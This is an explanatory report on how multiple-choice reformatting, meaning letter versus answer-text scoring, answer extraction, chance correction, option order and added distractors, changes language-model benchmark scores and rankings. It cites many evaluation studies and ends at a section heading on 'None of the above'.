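# Multiple-choice reformatting as a hidden confound in AI capability evaluations

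## How a question becomes a multiple-choice score

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers, researchers and governments judge them largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for marking the responses. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 40% used multiple-choice questions for at least part of the test and 18.5% used nothing else.

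Researchers often change a question's format by writing options for an open question, removing them from a multiple-choice one, adding more wrong answers, or changing the rule for scoring a model's output. The knowledge being tested stays roughly the same, but scores can change a lot, and sometimes the models' ranking changes too. This matters most when scores inform decisions. Developers use them to compare training methods and in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could materially help someone cause serious harm and so inform decisions on safeguards or release. One widely used test of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), consists entirely of multiple-choice questions.

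### One item with its options on show

Which material makes up most of Earth's core: (A) basalt, (B) iron, (C) magma or (D) quartz? *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this question, from a set of grade-school science questions, to illustrate how evaluators score models. The question text without its options is the stem. Iron is correct, so the answer key lists B. The three wrong options are distractors. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) describes distractors as plausible-sounding answers meant to expose misunderstandings.

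In letter scoring the model writes nothing. The evaluator feeds it the stem, the four lettered options and the cue "Answer:", then looks up how probable the model makes each letter as the next piece of text. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, give the rule formally. In slightly simplified notation it is

chosen letter = the ℓ in {A, B, C, D} with the highest P(ℓ | stem, options)

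Suppose the model puts probability 0.40 on B, 0.35 on C, 0.15 on A and D together, and 0.10 on words that are not option letters. The item counts as correct, just as it would if B had 0.99. The score does not reflect B's narrow margin over C (magma) or the 0.10 on other words.

To get this mark, a model needs both the fact about the core and the ability to connect the word "iron" with the letter B, a skill that small or lightly trained models may lack. Typography can also interfere. Gu and colleagues put a space before each letter in the option list, because most tokenizers (the programs that cut text into the units a model processes) treat a letter at the start of a line and a letter after a space as different units.

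### Scoring the text of each answer

Answer-text scoring, often called cloze scoring, does away with the letters. The model receives only the stem and the cue. The evaluator appends "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" in turn and measures how probable the model finds each continuation. The method came into use with the evaluation of GPT-3 in 2020. Its usual form is

score of answer a = log P(a | stem) / length of a

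and the answer with the highest score wins. The numerator is a sum of log probabilities, one for each piece of the answer given the stem and the pieces before it. Each extra piece can only lower the sum, so without the division short answers would have an advantage.

Dividing an answer's log probability by its length can change which answer wins, and so can the way length is counted. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, count tokens, while Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, count characters. In an invented example, "iron" has a log probability of −2.00 and "magma" has −2.45, so iron wins before division. Dividing by their lengths of four and five characters gives −0.500 and −0.490, so magma wins. Gu and colleagues also count the space before the word, which makes the lengths five and six and the scores −0.400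 and −0.408, so iron wins again. This effect needs a near-tie, but a benchmark with thousands of items contains plenty of them.

Another adjustment, described in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022), divides the probability of the answer after the question by its probability after the bare cue "Answer:". This keeps "iron" from scoring higher than "basalt" merely because it is a more common word.

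When each option is scored as a separate continuation of the question, the model cannot compare the four options because they never appear together in the prompt. An option such as "none of the above" also makes no sense as a continuation. Qian and colleagues also test a hybrid that lists the options without letters and then scores the text of each, so the model can compare them without having to produce a letter.

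Whether a model is scored on option letters or answer text can determine whether it appears to know the material. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that nearly all have four options. The model got 72.4% with answer-text scoring and 26.5% with lettered options, which is about what guessing would give. Biderman and colleagues concluded from the completions that the model was failing to follow the task and output format.

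### Several right answers, or no options at all

In the multiple-response format, the model must select every correct option and gets credit only for the exact set. The item about Earth's core becomes "Which of these metals make up most of Earth's core?", with the options (A) copper, (B) iron, (C) nickel and (D) zinc. The key is now B and C. A model that selects only iron gets no credit, though it would have received full marks on the original item. Guessing is also much less likely to succeed. Four options allow 15 non-empty selections, so a random selection is correct one time in 15. If the instructions specify that exactly two options are correct, the chance rises to one in six.

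In the free-response format, the model sees only the stem and writes its own answer. Balepur and colleagues argue for this format as a test of producing an answer, which they treat as a separate skill from recognising one. Not every multiple-choice item can be converted to this format. A stem that asks "which of the following" has to be rephrased, and one that asks for the best of several defensible answers may have no definite answer without the options.

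Free-form answers are also harder to mark. "Iron", "mostly iron, with some nickel" and "an iron–nickel alloy" all deserve credit, and "metal" perhaps does not, but an exact string match against "iron" accepts only the first. Evaluators therefore often use answer matching, in which a language model judges whether the response agrees with a reference answer. Biderman and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being evaluated.

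### Reading the answer out of generated text

Multiple-choice scoring can also require interpreting a model's prose. Many commercial services do not disclose the probabilities needed for letter scoring, and a reasoning model, which is trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, has no meaningful "next letter" straight after the question. In these cases, the evaluator shows the model the options, lets it write a response, and extracts a letter from that response. The simplest extractors search for fixed patterns such as "The answer is B", while others use a second language model trained to extract answers.

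Molfese and colleagues compared these methods with human judgments. They ran eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a cleaned version of MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional knowledge, and four annotators identified the option chosen in each of 1,000 responses. When the prompt demanded a fixed answer format, pattern matching agreed with the annotators almost perfectly, scoring 97.9 on Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, here scaled to 100). With chain-of-thought prompts, its agreement was 84.3. Letter scoring had its lowest agreement, 74.7, when the prompt left the format open, which means that the most probable first letter was often not the answer the model went on to give.

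These errors can change a conclusion. Reasoning before answering gave the eight models no benefit on the full benchmark when pattern matching extracted their answers (57.6%, against 57.7% for the fixed format), but a benefit when a language model extracted them (60.3% against 58.0%). The patterns found no answer in 8.2% of the chain-of-thought responses, which were therefore marked wrong.

A response might reason that the answer is iron and then end with "Answer: C", a different option. The annotators marked such contradictions as having no valid answer, but the language-model extractors usually reported a letter. On 1,000 responses that Molfese and colleagues had altered to contain this fault, the better of the two extractors flagged 1.9%. The extractors also sometimes solved the question themselves when a response was ambiguous, so the score reflected the extractor's knowledge. Larger current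 models probably follow a requested format more reliably than these eight did, but the extractor still needs to be checked.

### Correcting for guessing

A model with no knowledge of geology still gets about one four-option item in four. Chance correction rescales a score so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. For a raw score s on items with k options,

corrected score = (s − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

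After correcting for chance, a raw score of 70% on four-option questions becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 60%. The same raw score becomes 40% with two options and about 67% with ten.

The correction formula assumes that a model knows a share c of the answers and guesses evenly among all k options on the rest. Its expected score is then c + (1 − c)/k, and solving for c gives the correction. If c is 60% and each item has four options, the model answers 60 of 100 items from knowledge and, on average, guesses 10 of the other 40 correctly. Examiners have long made the same correction by dividing the number of wrong answers by k − 1 and subtracting the result from the number of right answers, which here gives 70 − 30/3 = 60. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace that version to 1924.

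Real test-takers seldom fit the assumption that they either know an answer or guess blindly. Kanzow and colleagues expect most examinees to have partial knowledge and to make informed guesses. A model that can always rule out two of the four options and then picks blindly between the other two will score 50% on average. The correction turns this into 33%, as if the model knew a third of the answers outright and none of the rest. Chance correction therefore puts scores from tests with different numbers of options on a common scale, but it removes only the credit for blind guessing. If the know-or-guess assumption held exactly, a corrected multiple-choice score would match the free-response score on the same questions, and any remaining gap is a sign that the formats differ in some other way.

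### Ability, format and their interaction

A confound is something that varies along with the factor under study and could produce the observed difference by itself. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday physical reasoning in more than 100 languages, introduces one by applying answer-text scoring to base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and having instruction-tuned models generate their answers. There are sensible reasons for this split, but if a tuned model outscores its base version, readers cannot tell from the two scores alone how much of the difference comes from the training and how much from the format.

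It helps to write a score as a sum:

score = ability + format effect + format-by-model interaction + noise

Ability here is the model's average level across the formats considered. The format effect is the shift a format causes equally in all models' scores, and the interaction is any additional shift it causes in a particular model's score. Noise covers chance in which questions are on the test and any randomness in the output.

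The following numbers are invented.

| | Options shown | No options | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 45 | −25 |
| Model B | 65 | 50 | −15 |
| A minus B | +5 | −5 | −10 |

Removing the options lowers the two models' scores by 20 points on average, which is the format effect. Model A's score falls 10 points more than Model B's, and that difference is the interaction. A scores five points higher than B with options and five points lower without them. Both models average 57.5 across the two formats, so anyone who considers the formats equally good measures of ability has no reason to rate either model higher.

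Subtracting B's score from A's within a single format cancels the format effect, which is the same in both scores, and leaves the difference in ability, the difference in interaction and some noise. If both models had lost exactly 20 points, A would have kept its five-point lead and the choice of format would not have mattered for the comparison. The format effect cancels only if both models took the test in the same format. If A's score of 70 with options is compared with B's score of 50 without them, the apparent gap includes the whole format effect.

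Comparing a score with a fixed threshold doesn't cancel out the effect of the format, even if that effect is the same for every model. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 60 on some hazardous subject. Both invented models cross that threshold with options and neither does without them. The same would happen with no interaction, since a uniform loss of 20 points would take A from 70 to 50 and B from 65 to 45. An interaction adds an error specific to the model under test. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* (Pink, Meisel and colleagues, 2026) shows how the same problem arises in human examinations. With five options per item, a candidate who knows half the answers and guesses the rest can expect 60% under plain scoring, 50% under the correction for guessing and 20% when each wrong answer loses a full point. These rules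 never change the order of candidates who answer every item. But if the pass mark stays at 60%, the share of answers a candidate needs to know to pass rises from 50% under the first rule to 60% under the second and 75% under the third.

Some thresholds are the scores that human experts reached on the same items in the same format. Comparing a model's score with such a threshold cancels the part of the format effect that models and people share. The remaining concern is whether the format helps models more than it helps people.

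Measurement statisticians already make this distinction in generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores by source. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies the theory to language models that grade learners' English. Relative error includes only the variation that changes the order of the things being measured. Absolute error, which is the one that matters for cut scores, also includes the variation that moves every score up or down together. In Kishore's simulated data, a single combination of prompt and model had a reliability of 0.74 for ranking and 0.67 for absolute levels.

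Adding questions does not reduce the interaction between model and answer format. At a true score of 70%, the standard error from sampling questions is about 1.4 points with 1,000 items and 0.5 with 10,000, while the 10-point interaction in the table stays at 10. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derives that when language models act as judges on a benchmark, the term for the interaction between system and judge shrinks with the number of judges and does not depend on the number of items. The same algebra applies if answer formats replace judges. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the scoring method similarly, as a source of error that shrinks only when researchers aggregate across designs. When they do not aggregate, it recommends reporting how much the result depends on the scoring method. Researchers can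 estimate the interaction directly by running every model in more than one format.

The sizes of the terms in the sum depend on the scale. Correcting the with-options column of the table for guessing among four options gives A 60 and B about 53. The average format effect then drops from 20 points to about 9, because more than half of it was credit for lucky guesses, while the interaction grows from 10 to nearly 12. The two models still swap ranks, as they would under any rescaling that preserves order within each format. The format effect also depends on the test. Lee and colleagues found that 22 models averaged 63.6% with letter scoring and 40.1% with answer-text scoring on MMLU, but 34.4% and 70.8% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most likely continuation of a short scene.

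Reversals like the invented one do occur. Qian and colleagues trained six Norwegian models on different collections of text and ranked them under two evaluation setups, one with answer-text scoring and one with lettered options. The rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.6, which for six models without ties means that 12 of the 15 pairs swapped order. The setups also differed in their metric and in how they rescaled and averaged the scores, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the format alone. Still, a developer who chose the top-ranked training collection under one setup would have found it ranked last under the other.

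### Why the format goes unreported

Published results usually give the benchmark's name, a percentage and perhaps the number of solved examples in the prompt, but not the scoring rule. Gu and colleagues found two published scores for the model Llama 3 8B on "25-shot ARC-Challenge", a harder set of school science questions with 25 solved examples in the prompt. Meta's documentation gave 78.6%, using lettered options, and a public leaderboard gave 60.2%, using answer text.

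The older Llama 2 13B scored 67.6% in Meta's figures and 59.4% on the leaderboard. The newer model leads it by 11 points in Meta's figures, but the two are only 0.8 points apart on the leaderboard. The gap between them therefore changes by about 10 points depending on the source, though other details of the two setups may have contributed. Gu and colleagues conclude that simply stating "model X scores Y" on this benchmark is "generally uninterpretable".

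Much of the omission comes from habit. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a widely used software library for running benchmarks, compare the process to a game of telephone. One team publishes a benchmark, others rewrite the code to suit their own models, and later papers state only that they follow an earlier paper's setup, which may itself have been published without code. For several well-known models, Biderman and colleagues had to infer which prompt style the developers had probably used on ARC by testing the candidates to see which reproduced the published scores. Papers also leave out simpler facts. In an audit of 628 papers, Anand found that fewer than one in four stated whether the authors had run their evaluation more than once.

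A low score does not show whether a model lacks the knowledge or cannot handle the format. Biderman and colleagues imagine that lettered options had been the standard from the start. GPT-NeoX-20B would then have scored near chance, and its developers might well have concluded that their training data was worthless and spent months trying to fix it.

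## Putting the same options in a different order

Reordering the options is about the smallest format change possible. The question, the four options and the correct answer stay the same, and a person who knows that Earth's core is mostly iron will pick iron wherever it appears in the list. If a model's score changes, the cause is either the new order or randomness in the model's output.

### The first reordering studies

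Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions with three to five options. They reported that reordering the options produced accuracy gaps of about 13 to 75 percentage points. These are gaps between the best and worst orders for each question, chosen using the answer key, so a question that the model gets right in some orders and wrong in others counts as right in the best-case score and wrong in the worst-case score. On high-school chemistry, GPT-4 scored 71.9% in the original order, 90.1% at best and 48.3% at worst.

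An evaluator who shuffles the options without looking at the answer key will see neither extreme. The gap is better understood as the share of questions whose mark depends on the order, though some of that share is due to luck. A program that made a new random guess for each of the 24 possible orders of four options would show a gap of nearly 100 points. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attributed the gap to the model being undecided between two or three options, so that their placement determines which one it picks. As evidence, they found that the gap grew with the model's error rate.

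Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter. When every correct answer was A, LLaMA 30B's score rose from 53.1% to 68.2%, overtaking GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose score fell from 67.2% to 65.3%. When every correct answer was D, LLaMA 30B's score fell to 41.2%. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, showed that minor changes to popular benchmarks could shift models by up to eight places on a leaderboard. They changed the method of selecting the answer as well as the order of the options, so the eight-place shift does not isolate the effect of order.

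### Preferring a letter or preferring a place

LLaMA 30B's gain at A could come from a preference for the letter A or for whichever option comes first. The usual way to detect such preferences is to rotate the options. Each option moves down one place and the last moves to the top, until every option has appeared once in each position. Over the four rotations of the Earth's-core item, iron appears at B, C, D and A. A model that reliably identifies the correct answer chooses those letters in turn, while one that always answers A picks basalt, quartz, magma and iron, and is right once in four.

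Rotating the options alone cannot show whether the model favors a letter or a position, because A always comes first. The evaluator has to move the letters separately.

| Change | List as shown | Choice of a model that favours the letter A | Choice of a model that favours the first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A basalt, B iron, C magma, D quartz | basalt | basalt |
| Options rotated | A quartz, B basalt, C iron, D magma | quartz | quartz |
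| Letters rotated | D basalt, A iron, B magma, C quartz | iron | basalt |

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models this way, once with the letters shuffled and once with no letters. Shuffling the letters removes any link between letter and position, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on MMLU still varied almost as much as before with the letter of the correct answer. Removing the letters eliminated most of this variation. The team concluded that a preference for particular letters was a primary cause, and that preferences for positions were real but irregular, still pronounced in LLaMA 30B and marginal in GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the open models, however, removing the letters also meant switching to answer-text scoring, so that comparison changed two things at once.

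A fixed preference for a certain letter or position cannot explain every order effect. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used questions with 20 options and rearranged only those that the model had already ruled out, so the serious candidates kept their original letters and positions. This still changed 15.3% of the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Rearranging only the candidates changed 14.0%, and shuffling all the options changed 17.8%.

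### Two measures of order sensitivity

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, measured order sensitivity in two ways. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model does not choose the same option in every rotation. The comparison is between the options' contents, so a model that answers A four times has flipped. RStd, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, is the standard deviation of accuracy across the positions of the correct answer:

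RStd = √[ Σ (accuracy with the correct answer at position j − mean accuracy)² / k ]

where the sum runs over the k positions. If a model scores 80%, 70%, 60% and 70% with the correct answer at A, B, C and D, its RStd is about 7 points.

Their results for direct answers to 1,140 MMLU questions show how far the two measures can part. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate | RStd |
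|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 22.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 20.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3 | 31.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1 | 54.7 | 5.6 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 does almost equally well wherever the correct answer stands, yet it changes its choice on more than a fifth of the questions. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, explain how this can happen. Over a full set of rotations, a question that does not flip is either right every time or wrong every time, so it adds equally to the accuracy at every letter. Only the flipping questions can make those accuracies differ, which gives an exact identity:

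RStd = flip rate × standard deviation, across letters, of accuracy on the flipping questions

A model can therefore have an RStd of 2 points if it flips on 10% of questions with a strong lean (a deviation of 20 points) or on 40% with a mild lean (5 points).

Accuracy can move independently of both measures. When Hanna and Feng asked Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, its RStd fell from 5.6 to 0.8 and its accuracy rose by 6.5 points, but its flip rate fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote an answer before seeing the options and then matched it to one of them, its flip rate fell by 7.6 points and its RStd by 1.6, but its accuracy did not change significantly. A lower RStd therefore doesn't prove that a test is more reliable, since half the answers may still depend on the order of the options. Some of the flips may be noise, because commercial services do not always return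 the same answer to the same prompt, and Hanna and Feng did not repeat the rotations to check.

### How much order still matters

In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on a suite of medical benchmarks. They ran almost all the multiple-choice tests three times, once with the answer options in their original order and twice with them shuffled, and measured the spread between the highest and lowest scores. Smaller models tended to have larger spreads, but some frontier models had large spreads too. On M-ARC, a small and difficult medical test, Grok 4's scores spread over 11 points.

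Any model's scores will vary somewhat across three runs, so Warner and colleagues also repeated M-ARC with the order held fixed. Grok 4's spread shrank to 2 points, which suggests that order was the main cause. The spread fell from 5 points to 3 for GPT-5.1 and from 5 to 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5.1, more than half of the spread seen with shuffled options therefore also appears with the order fixed. Studies that report only the shuffled spread will overstate the effect of order.

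Other evidence suggests that order barely matters for the strongest models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test and found no position bias in any of eight models. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed within two points of their original accuracy. Shuffling changed the outcome on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for frontier models and on 25% to 30% for small ones. There were about as many gains as losses, so the small models' total scores again stayed stable even though many of their answers changed.

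Part of the difference between the law and medical results may lie in the difficulty of the tests. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study in which Tamba tried every answer order on four commercial models and could detect position bias only where accuracy lay between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that band, ceiling effects hid it. Ok and colleagues derive the limit. Every flipping question produces at least one wrong answer across the k rotations, so

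flip rate ≤ k × (1 − accuracy)

With four options, a model that averages 98% accuracy can flip on at most 8% of the questions, while a model that averages 75% could flip on all of them. Across the 41 models and 12 benchmarks tested, the flip rate closely tracked accuracy, falling as accuracy rose, even where this limit did not constrain it. A model unaffected by option order on an easy test may still be affected on a test hard enough to be informative.

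### Scoring 95% on nonsense

The solved examples that often precede a test question have an order too. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built a benchmark, NonsenseQA, to isolate what a model can gain from such cues. Each of its 1,000 questions is a string of five to 20 random words, followed by four options of one to six random words, one of them randomly marked correct. Knowledge can't help with these questions, so a model should score 25%.

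Nowak and colleagues gave 13 open models five solved examples before each question. They reordered the options so that, in each arrangement, the correct answer had the same letter in all five examples and the test question. A model could therefore answer correctly by repeating the letter from the examples. When the models answered with letters as usual, their average accuracy across arrangements ranged from 40% to 95%. Three models exceeded 95% in at least one arrangement, and two of them, Nemotron Cascade 8B and gpt-oss-20b, averaged just above 95%.

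The models used the pattern differently. gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning contained open references to the answers in the examples. Qwen3-8B's did not, but the model still averaged 67%. Nowak and colleagues state that accuracy is around 25% when the answers keep their original random positions. That would confirm that the models need the pattern, but their results table lists much higher scores for that condition.

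The 95% is an extreme case, because real benchmarks do not put every answer at the same letter, and spotting a pattern in the examples is a kind of skill. But the same manipulation also changes scores on real questions. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Nemotron 3 Nano scored 63.9% in the original order and averaged 84.8% across all the arrangements.

*ABCD* proposes a protocol that replaces each option letter with a dash and requires the model to repeat the full text of its chosen option, which a small text-similarity model then matches to the list. On NonsenseQA, asking for the full text reduced the bias more than removing the letters did, and doing both worked best. According to a summary of the paper on the conference's website, most of the models that had scored 95% fell back to roughly 25%. The results in the paper's table are less favourable, with Nemotron Cascade 8B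 still averaging 49% and gpt-oss-20b 54%.

Across five real benchmarks, the protocol cut the variance in accuracy between arrangements to about a third of what it had been. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question, it made no overall difference. Nowak and colleagues say they do not try to correct for position, and an option marked with a dash can still come first.

Changing the protocol also reverses some comparisons. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-oss-20b averaged 54.8% with letters, against 49.2% for Gemma 3 12B. With dashes and full-text answers, it averaged 42.8% against Gemma's 55.6%, so a lead of nearly 6 points became a deficit of nearly 13. The letter scores may overstate gpt-oss-20b's ability because it is good at copying from the examples, and the full-text scores may understate it because the model has trouble with the new answer format. These averages cannot distinguish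 between the two explanations.

### Whether random shuffling is enough

Shuffling the options, or averaging over several orders, is an easy way to stop a model from scoring higher just because the answer key happens to contain many of the letters it tends to choose. Averaged over the four placements in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, LLaMA 30B scores 53.4% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 67.2%. Both averages are close to the original scores, and LLaMA 30B loses the lead it gained when every answer was at A.

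The bias still lowers the average, by an amount that can differ between models. Suppose that models X and Y both favour the right answer on 70 questions out of 100, but only slightly on 20 of those 70. On those 20, X chooses the answer it slightly favours, while Y chooses option A. Both strongly favour a wrong answer on the other 30 questions.

| Correct answer at | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
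| Model X | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Model Y | 70 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 55 |

Shuffling spreads the correct answers evenly across positions for both models, but Y still scores 15 points below a model with the same knowledge. If both models had Y's position bias, both would average 55, and only a comparison with a fixed threshold would be distorted. Y's 55 can be accepted as its true score if choosing reliably from a list counts as part of the ability, but it understates what Y knows.

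Real models differ in how much the order of the options affects their scores. In *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation*, López, Kesiraju and Luque (2025) tested four models that answer questions about sound recordings, with the options in all 24 orders. On the benchmark MMAU, Kimi-Audio led Qwen2.5-Omni by 71.1% to 68.2% in the default order but trailed by 63.8% to 68.1% on the average of all orders. Kimi-Audio answered 33% of the questions correctly in every order, against 49% for Qwen2.5-Omni, so requiring a correct answer in every order widens the gap from about 4 points to 16. In *Senses Wide Shut* (2026), a study of models that process video and sound, shuffling the options changed the scores of five of eight open models by 2 points or less on a test of detecting misleading content, but one model lost 11.2 points and another gained 5.4.

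An evaluator can recover some of the lost accuracy by combining a model's answers across orders before marking them, rather than averaging the marks. If the evaluator adds up the probability each option receives over the four rotations, each option has been in position A once. Y's preference for A then cancels out, its slight leanings determine the answer, and it scores 70. When the probabilities aren't available, evaluators usually take a majority vote instead. In Hanna and Feng's MMLU runs, voting over the rotations raised Llama 3.1 8B by 2.8 points and GPT-4.1 mini by 0.3, which also suggests that order lowers some models' accuracy more than others'. A vote would not help Y, because it answers A in all four rotations and so votes for four different options.

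Ok and colleagues tested how well such repairs keep model rankings stable. On tests with at least three options, 15.4% of model pairs changed order in at least one rotation. Some of these pairs were presumably near-ties that a small shift could reverse. The figure stayed at 15.4% after they estimated each model's general preference for each letter and divided it out. It fell to 10.6% when they combined each order with its reverse by multiplying the two probabilities that each option received. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points.

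## Adding distractors or making them harder

Adding wrong options to every question lowers a model's score even if option order never affects its choices, because blind guesses succeed less often. Suppose a model has the knowledge to answer 60% of the questions, however many options they have, and guesses evenly on the rest. Its expected score is 60 + 40/4 = 70% with four options, 60 + 40/10 = 64% with ten, and 60.4% with a hundred.

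For a model that knows a share c of the answers, going from k options to m costs

loss = (1 − c) × (1/k − 1/m)

Going from four options to ten lowers the chance of a correct random guess from 25% to 10%, so a model's score drops by 15% of the share of questions it can't answer. That is 1.5 points for a model that knows 90% of the answers and 12 points for one that knows 20%. The gap between the two models widens, but their order stays the same. Chance correction removes the effect. Without it, a model that knows 60% of the answers would score above a fixed threshold of 65% with four options and below it with ten.

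### Tempting distractors and useless ones

The formula treats all wrong options as equally tempting. Suppose we add a fifth option to the question about Earth's core. Adding "cheese" won't hurt a model that can rule it out, but if we add "nickel", a model that chose iron only because basalt, magma and quartz looked worse may change its answer.

*MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning based on fables, cut the options from eight to five by removing distractors that models had not chosen. GPT-4o's score rose from 71.7% to 73.1% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 63.1% to 63.9%. The guessing formula predicts larger gains, of 2.4 and 3.2 points.

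Plausible distractors can lower scores more than the formula predicts. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions, starting with the right answer and one distractor, then adding each question's other distractors one at a time. The table compares Qwen2.5 7B's results on MedQA, a set of US licensing-exam questions, with the formula's predictions from the two-option score.

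| Options | Actual score | Predicted by guessing alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| 3 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| 4 | 59.5 | 63.7 |
| 5 | 56.1 | 61.3 |

The model lost almost 20 points, about 5 more than guessing explains. Guo and colleagues also found that larger models lose fewer points when distractors are added. On MedQA, adding a third option lowered the score of Qwen2.5 1.5B by 14 points and that of the 72B version by 7. Some of this difference arises because a model that knows more answers guesses less often, so it has fewer lucky guesses to lose. But if guessing were the only cause, a fourth option would lower the score by half as much as the third. On difficult clinical cases from a medical journal, the 72B model lost 10 points with the third option and another 7 with the fourth, which suggests that the later distractors were drawing it away from answers it would otherwise have got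 right.

The effect of adding options also depends on the task. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) compares questions with five options to questions with eleven. On school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o and the Llama models showed no significant difference, presumably because a model can work out the number first and then look for it in the list. On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, the accuracy of the final choice changed significantly for every model.

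### A hundred options

Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked models to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error among sentences that had none. They kept the same 30 faulty sentences throughout and varied the number of correct ones around them, running 1,000 random draws for each. An "easy" pool supplied only simple sentences as distractors, and a "full" pool supplied simple and complex ones. These are the chance-corrected scores of four of the five models:

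| Model | Easy, 4 options | Easy, 100 options | Full, 4 options | Full, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 85.6 |
| A.X-4.0 | 96.9 | 95.1 | 85.3 | 56.2 |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 98.5 | 79.8 | 90.1 | 20.4 |
| EXAONE-4.0 | 99.8 | 71.2 | 74.9 | 13.1 |

The scores are already corrected for guessing, so lucky guesses cannot account for these drops. The models' ranking also changes. With the full pool, HyperCLOVAX-Think leads A.X-4.0 by about 5 points at four options and trails it by about 36 at a hundred. The pool matters as much as the number of options, since EXAONE-4.0 scores about the same with four options from the full pool as with a hundred from the easy one. However, the test is narrow because it covers only thirty errors. Each added option is also another sentence to check for mistakes, which isn't the case in an ordinary knowledge question.

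### MMLU-Pro changed the questions too

The best-known expansion of this kind is MMLU-Pro (2024), which raised the number of options from MMLU's four to as many as ten. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) notes that MMLU-Pro also replaced noisy questions with harder ones, so the drop in scores from MMLU has several causes. In the *WiCkeD* tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.7% on MMLU and 42.5% on MMLU-Pro. The lower chance of guessing correctly among ten options explains about 7 of those 22 points. Qwen2.5 72B fell from 86.0% to 67.1%, and the lower chance of guessing correctly explains about 3 of those 19 points. The remaining 15 or 16 points could come from harder questions, more tempting distractors or both.

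*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) isolates the effect of the number of options by keeping each MMLU-Pro question and its right answer fixed and sampling distractors to make versions with two, four, six, eight and ten options. The researchers trained models on these versions using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and then tested each trained model on every version. A mismatch between the number of options in training and in testing affected accuracy. For mismatches of equal size, training with more options than the test was generally better than training with fewer, though the advantage varied by model. The researchers suggest that models overfit to the number of options they saw in training. A ten-option test could therefore favour a training method simply because it used ten-option questions.

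### Four options against five on the same medical questions

Medbullets contains 308 clinical questions in the style of the later US medical licensing exams. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024) introduced it in four-option and five-option versions. The fifth option should lower the score by 1 point for a model that knows 80% of the answers and by 3 points for one that knows 40%, according to the guessing formula.

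Warner and colleagues ran both versions in *Medmarks*. They reasoned that a model confident in its answers should be barely affected by one more wrong option. Smaller models generally lost the most accuracy, and some of the losses were large. Grok 4 lost more than the other frontier models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra distractor, because the runs also shuffled the options, and Grok 4 was unusually sensitive to order on another test in the same suite. Small losses are also hard to interpret, since 1 point on Medbullets is only three questions.

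### Replacing an option with "None of the above"

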